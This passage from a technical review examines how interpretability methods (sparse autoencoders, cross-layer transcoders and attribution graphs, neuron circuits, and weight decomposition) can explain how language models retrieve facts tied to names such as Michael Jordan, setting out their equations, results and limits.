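$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b.$$

Here $f$ is a list of feature activations, $g$ is a non-linear function such as ReLU, and $b$ and $c$ are learned constants. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training reduces the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the size of $f$, which keeps most of the activations at zero. This describes $x$ as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that smaller activations reduce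 the penalty even when the same features stay active, so training shrinks them and leaves some error in $\hat{x}$. The TopK variant instead keeps a fixed number of activations, which researchers choose directly.

Suppose researchers trained an SAE on the residual stream after layer 6 and found a feature that activates on the names of basketball players. Like the probe made from head L16H20, the feature would show that the sport is present as a direction, but finding it would not require a list of athletes. The feature would not explain how the model produced that direction, because the SAE receives only the finished vectors. If a lookup table of names replaced MLPs 2 to 6 and wrote exactly the same vectors, the same training would produce the same dictionary.

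A feature's label needs testing before it can be trusted. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The feature activated on references to the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. Its strongest activations occurred only when the bridge was present. When Anthropic fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge, so the feature also affected the output. But *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post about the same study, objects that the text is usually unrelated to the bridge when the feature is active. Both observations can be true because the specificity test covered only the strongest activations. A "Michael Jordan" feature could likewise be a reliable sign of Jordan only when it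 is strongly active.

Another test is whether a feature isolates one attribute of a person. The vector at the end of a name contains the person's sport, nationality, birthplace and much else, and a feature labelled "basketball" might carry several of these at once. Researchers could copy the activations of the supposed basketball features from a run about Michael Jordan into a run about the baseball player George Brett, then ask the model for Brett's sport and birthplace. The sport should change and the birthplace should not. The test needs both questions because copying the whole vector would change both answers, while copying an irrelevant feature would change neither. The second question should be about something the sport doesn't determine, so Brett's team would be a poor choice. Ravfogel and colleagues' edits to subject embeddings passed a similar test in a one-layer transformer, but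 they used linear maps fitted to known attributes, whereas an SAE is trained without attribute labels.

### Which names get a feature

A dictionary has a limited number of features, and training uses them for common concepts first. Suppose a concept occurs at a fraction $p$ of token positions, and adds 1 to the squared error each time if the dictionary has no feature for it. A dedicated feature removes this error but incurs a sparsity penalty $\lambda$, which is smaller than 1. The average saving is

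$$p\,(1-\lambda),$$

which is proportional to how often the concept occurs. If a dictionary has room for $N$ concepts, the best choice is therefore the $N$ most frequent ones. If frequency is inversely proportional to rank, as it roughly is for words, a concept half as frequent needs a dictionary twice as large. Under this assumption, covering an athlete whose name is 1,000 times rarer than Michael Jordan's would take a dictionary about 1,000 times larger than one that just includes Jordan.

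This calculation treats every concept as a single direction. A concept with a continuous range of values, such as a date, could take up many features and leave fewer for rare names.

Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet reported a systematic relationship between how often a concept occurs and the dictionary size needed to represent it. The team trained dictionaries of 1, 4 and 34 million features. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name streets in many of them, but the team found features in the largest dictionary for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. A missing feature therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, so a list of features can't serve as an inventory of what a model knows.

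Larger dictionaries would help, but they may need to be enormous. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* calculates that Anthropic's largest dictionary has about 2,800 features per dimension if Sonnet's residual stream is as wide as GPT-3's. The post also cites theoretical and experimental work suggesting that the number of things a model can learn is proportional to the square of its width. For a width of 12,000, the square is 144 million, about four times the size of that dictionary, although the constant of proportionality is unknown. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) also concludes that SAEs have to be very large to recover all the relevant features.

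A feature's frequency affects how reliably SAEs learn it, as well as whether they learn it at all. In experiments on synthetic data, *Position* (2025), a paper on the consistency of SAE features, found that dictionary size relative to the data largely determines which features training learns reproducibly. The link between a feature's frequency and its reproducibility became stronger as dictionaries grew. A feature for a little-known athlete might therefore appear in one training run but not the next, even with the same model and data.

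An SAE with no feature for a particular athlete could still describe his vector as the sum of "basketball player", "American" and a feature for his surname, which would be enough to explain the model's answer about his sport. The part of the vector that distinguishes him from other American basketball players with that surname would then end up in the reconstruction error. Under the hash-and-lookup hypothesis, that part would hold his code, so an SAE is likely to lose the information most useful for studying the lookup. Lawrence Chan expected a sufficiently wide SAE to recover a feature for a common name such as Michael Jordan, but was unsure how an SAE could work for one-off items without internal structure, such as canary strings.

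### Transcoders and the Michael Jordan prompt

An SAE reconstructs its own input, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Each transcoder feature therefore has an input direction and an output direction, like a neuron.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version in which a feature can write to several layers. In this cross-layer transcoder, a feature in layer $\ell$ reads the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ and contributes to the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}$ of its own layer and every later one:

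$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. To trace how the model reaches an answer, the team replaces the MLPs with these features and adds an error term wherever the prediction differs from the real output. It also fixes the attention weights and the normalisation at their values for the prompt. The influence of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is then

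$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear paths from $s$ to $t$. The influences on $t$ sum to its value before the threshold. Ameisen and colleagues draw the tokens, active features, error terms and possible answers as points, with the influences as arrows between them, and call the result an attribution graph.

One example uses the prompt from the athlete study, "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which an 18-layer research model completed with "basketball" at 65 per cent probability. The graph has two main paths. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that raise the scores of sports in general. The other runs from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities to features about basketball, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Some of the Jordan features also affect the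 answer directly through attention heads.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by intervening on the underlying model. Suppressing either the Jordan features or the sport features affected the answer strongly and the other group less, as expected if the paths are parallel. Suppressing the basketball features also had a large effect. These results agree with Chughtai and colleagues' finding in Pythia that the contributions of the subject and the question add up to the answer.

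The features at "Jordan" are less tidy. The team describes "a complex set of mechanisms" there and collected the features into one group by hand. The group includes features sensitive to "Michael", features for other celebrities and a layer 1 feature that already identifies the pair "Michael Jordan". Other features respond to both Jordan and unrelated things, including one that is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name.

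The layer 1 feature seems to explain how the tokens combine. The 18-layer model has no MLP in layer 0, so the feature's input contains only the token embeddings and what attention has added. The feature sums contributions from "Michael", "Jordan" and a few smaller sources, and its threshold makes the sum act as an AND of the two tokens. This is single-step detokenization, which Google DeepMind rejected for Pythia's neurons but which is possible in a transcoder because it has many more features. This one has 10 million across 17 layers, or nearly 600,000 per layer on average, which is enough for some to be specific to the most famous names.

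The feature identifies one entry in the lookup table that the real layer implements, and it shows in readable form which tokens trigger the entry and what the entry adds. It doesn't explain how the real neurons produce this output, because the transcoder replaced them with a different mechanism. Finding which neurons supply the feature's output is the problem Google DeepMind started with. The graph also takes the attention weights as given, so it can't explain why the model attends from "Jordan" to "Michael".

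Feature methods work better on arithmetic. For sums such as 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku for particular pairs of final digits, such as 6 and 9. They derived the same parallelogram constraint that limits a neuron reading a sum of name vectors, and concluded that these lookup features have to come before any feature for the total. There are only 100 pairs of final digits, and a feature for one pair is useful for every sum with those endings. But a feature for "Michael Jordan" is useful for only one person, so the features for names never add up to a short general rule. There is also no complete list of names to check features against, whereas the team could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. By doing so, they found that they had mislabelled some features when they looked only at example texts.

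### Errors and shortcuts in the graphs

The error terms account for a considerable part of the computation. For the 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent, with 88 features active per token. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the model's MLPs and left out the error terms, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of a varied set of prompts. They had excluded prompts on which the model was more than 80 per cent confident.

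They also measured how much of a graph's influence comes through features rather than error terms. In one representative graph, features and tokens accounted for 80 per cent of the important inputs to individual nodes. The figure was 61 per cent on a stricter measure that favours complete explanations from the prompt to the answer. Error terms matter for names because the dictionary is likely to lack a feature for a rare name, and the error terms would then carry the lookup.

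Another problem is that the layer where the lookup seems to happen depends on the type of transcoder. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in layer 1. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph does not show this reinforcement, so it is misleading if the real model works this way.

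The training penalty encourages such shortcuts. Each feature's penalty grows with its activation multiplied by the combined length of its output vectors. Suppose the real model recognises Jordan in layer 1 and writes a vector of length 3, then uses that vector to write a basketball vector of length 4 in layer 5. If activations are equal, two features, one for each layer, would have a penalty proportional to $3+4=7$. A single layer 1 feature that writes both vectors would have a penalty proportional to only $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. The post *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful* also argues that the penalty favours solutions without middle-layer features, though its evidence came from a few case studies.

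In Pythia's athlete circuit, the sport becomes readable gradually through layers 2 to 6, but a cross-layer transcoder might compress that process into one early feature. A "Michael Jordan" feature in layer 1 therefore wouldn't show that the model finishes the lookup there. Separate transcoders for each layer would locate the lookup better, although they leave more of the computation in the error terms. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* also found that cross-layer transcoders reveal interesting structure, with hints that they may break a computation up differently.

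Interventions reveal some of these failures. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed features in both the real and replacement models, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between the two models. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for showing how one step affects the next than for tracing the whole route from a name to an answer.

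### Neurons without a dictionary

Arora and colleagues question whether researchers need a learned dictionary at all. They compared neurons with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B by searching for the smallest set of units that could carry out a task while everything else stayed at its average. If $m(C)$ is the model's preference for the correct answer with only the circuit $C$ intact, the circuit's faithfulness is

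$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the complete model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit at its average. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's full preference. As a second check, removing the circuit and keeping the rest should bring the preference down to the baseline.

Two choices made neurons competitive. The first was to use neuron activations instead of the entries of the vector that an MLP writes to the residual stream, which earlier comparisons had used. This made circuits about 100 times smaller, probably because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, while the entries of the output vector have no special role. The second was to score each neuron with RelP, which multiplies the neuron's activation by a gradient computed after treating each non-linear step as a fixed linear one for the current input.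 With both choices, about 200 neurons were nearly enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on subject–verb agreement.

Unlike the agreement task, another of their tasks involves recalling facts from names. Its 50 questions ask for the capital of the state containing a city such as Dallas, as Lindsey and colleagues' prompt does. For Dallas, the method found 257 important neurons, from which the team selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. One neuron in the Dallas group, in layer 0, responds mainly to Houston, and another, in layer 5, responds to various places in Texas. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. In most of the questions, adjusting a single neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

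The layer 5 neuron resembles Pythia's baseball neuron, since it responds to a category that the place names share. It is good evidence that single neurons can carry the result of a lookup. Its description covers when it activates but not how its inputs produce the category, so it doesn't show how the earlier layers distinguish Texan places from others. The task is also much easier than the athlete task. It uses at most 50 cities, including some with one-word names such as Dallas, so it can't test how a layer separates hundreds of names that share tokens. Each circuit also explains only one prompt, and explaining how the facts are stored would require knowing what the same neurons do for other places.

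By contrast, Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder did much better than neurons, including on automatic ratings of how easy the units are to interpret. Arora and colleagues object that the neuron baseline selected neurons by how strongly they activated rather than by how much they contributed to the answer. The two results are compatible, because a small circuit can consist of neurons that are hard to label. Neurons have the advantage of leaving no reconstruction error. *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by Arora and colleagues, groups the neurons in a circuit and describes each group automatically.

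Evidence from other models supports analyzing neurons for some tasks. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in which short descriptions could predict when neurons activate strongly. Early name processing may be harder to analyze this way, since Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons with one clear meaning, such as detecting Python code, were mostly in the middle layers. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs may let newer models store more features without losing sparsity.

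To test whether neurons are a good unit for the lookup, one could trace circuits for all 1,500 athletes and count how many early-layer neurons each athlete needs. Neurons would be a good unit if a few were enough for each athlete and each neuron served a recognisable group of names. If every athlete needed hundreds of neurons with no visible pattern, the circuits would be faithful but would explain little.

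### Decomposing the weights

The methods so far start from activations, while the facts are in the weights. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights directly. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, present its newest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\, v_c^{\top}.$$

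Each part reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$. The sum can contain more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition.

VPD searches for parts of which only a few matter for any given input. A second network estimates each part's importance from 0 to 1. Removing any combination of the unimportant parts, wholly or partly, must leave the model's output almost unchanged, and an optimiser searches for the most damaging combination during training. This strict rule matters when two parts push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. A weaker rule that only tested removing both would discard them, but removing just one changes the output, so VPD keeps both.

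Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were in use after training, and an average of 205 mattered at each token position. The loss was 2.71 for the original model and 2.72 for all the parts together. Removing unimportant parts in various ways raised it to between 2.84 and 3.02, levels the original model had reached after 8 to 27 per cent of its training. The parts also failed badly when the optimiser had 160 steps instead of 20 to find a damaging combination of removals. The paper's examples of circuits concern gendered pronouns and closing brackets, and the researchers also edited by hand how the model predicts emotions. None of these experiments tested name lookup, and Pythia 2.8B is about 40 times larger than their model.

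VPD could nevertheless suit the problem well. Like VPD's decomposition, the weights that store facts in Garcia and colleagues' Hebbian memory are a sum of parts that each read one direction and write another. A perfect decomposition of such a memory would return one part per fact. Any MLP can also be written as a memory of random noise, but a name would then partly match many of the noise keys. VPD requires that few parts matter for each input, so it should favour the real facts over the noise.

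Interference could make the decomposition fail. If a network in superposition relies on errors that cancel, VPD's strict rule would count all the cancelling parts as important, and describing a single name might take thousands of them. One test would be to apply VPD to a small memory with known facts, then add facts until the parts no longer match them. This would show how much overlap the method can handle. Where the parts did match, they would show which weights hold which fact, even if the codes had no meaning.

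Goodfire's loss-curvature method divides weights more coarsely. It uses ordinary text to estimate how much the average loss depends on each direction in a weight matrix, then sets the directions that matter least to zero. These low-curvature directions mostly hold memorised items and other rarely used patterns.

After this edit, a language model kept only 3 to 16 per cent of its original accuracy on pure memorisation tasks, while its logical reasoning stayed the same or improved slightly. Arithmetic and answering factual questions from memory were in between, with factual recall closer to memorisation. In an image model trained with 10 per cent random labels, the edit lowered the share of mislabelled images for which the model reproduced the wrong label from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent, and raised the share it labelled correctly from 10.5 to 66.5 per cent.

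The results support the view that models store many facts separately from their general abilities, but the method removes thousands of facts together and doesn't identify which weights store facts about which person. Goodfire's tests don't include looking up attributes from names. The same edit could be a useful test of the hash-and-lookup hypothesis in Pythia. If the hypothesis is right, the model uses the hashing weights for every name and each lookup weight for fewer names, so removing the low-curvature directions should damage sport recall more in layers 5 and 6 than in layers 2 to 4. Within the lookup layers, little-known athletes should be affected first.

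### Treating the early layers as a black box

Since none of these methods has yet explained a name lookup in terms of the original weights, Google DeepMind's recommendation to leave that step unexplained is still a serious option. Researchers would use probes or SAEs to study the attributes in the multi-token embedding, and would study how later layers use those attributes. The team acknowledges that one could also call an entire language model a lookup table, but that this would be useless because there are so many possible texts. It considers the description reasonable for the early layers because their relevant inputs are the names of known entities, a far smaller set.

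Researchers can go through every row of a token embedding table, but nobody has a list of the names a model knows. If the lookup is a black box, they can examine only the names they think to try, so they would miss a harmful or false association that the model had learned for an obscure name they didn't test. They also couldn't predict which names the model will confuse, or change one stored fact and be sure that nothing else depends on the same weights.

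Not all lookups happen in the early layers. In the Dallas question, the model also has to retrieve Austin from Texas, and Texas isn't in the prompt. Arora and colleagues found a neuron for Texas in layer 21 and one associated with naming capitals in layer 23. Google DeepMind expected that multi-step recall might not follow the pattern of the athlete circuit. If later MLPs also work as lookup tables, treating the early layers as a black box leaves part of the same problem in the layers the team hoped to understand.

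Bushnaq and colleagues object more generally to explanations that stop at activations, because these replace the network's computation with simpler functions of a different form. That makes it hard to edit the weights predictably or to anticipate how the model will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Arora and colleagues prefer to get all they can from neurons before relying on learned features. Ameisen and colleagues take a middle position in practice, since they trace features through all layers but concede that matching a layer's output doesn't guarantee a matching mechanism. The attributes at "Jordan" may be enough for a researcher who wants to know why a model answered "basketball", but not for one who wants to verify everything the model has stored about a person, because the attributes have to be looked for one at a time.
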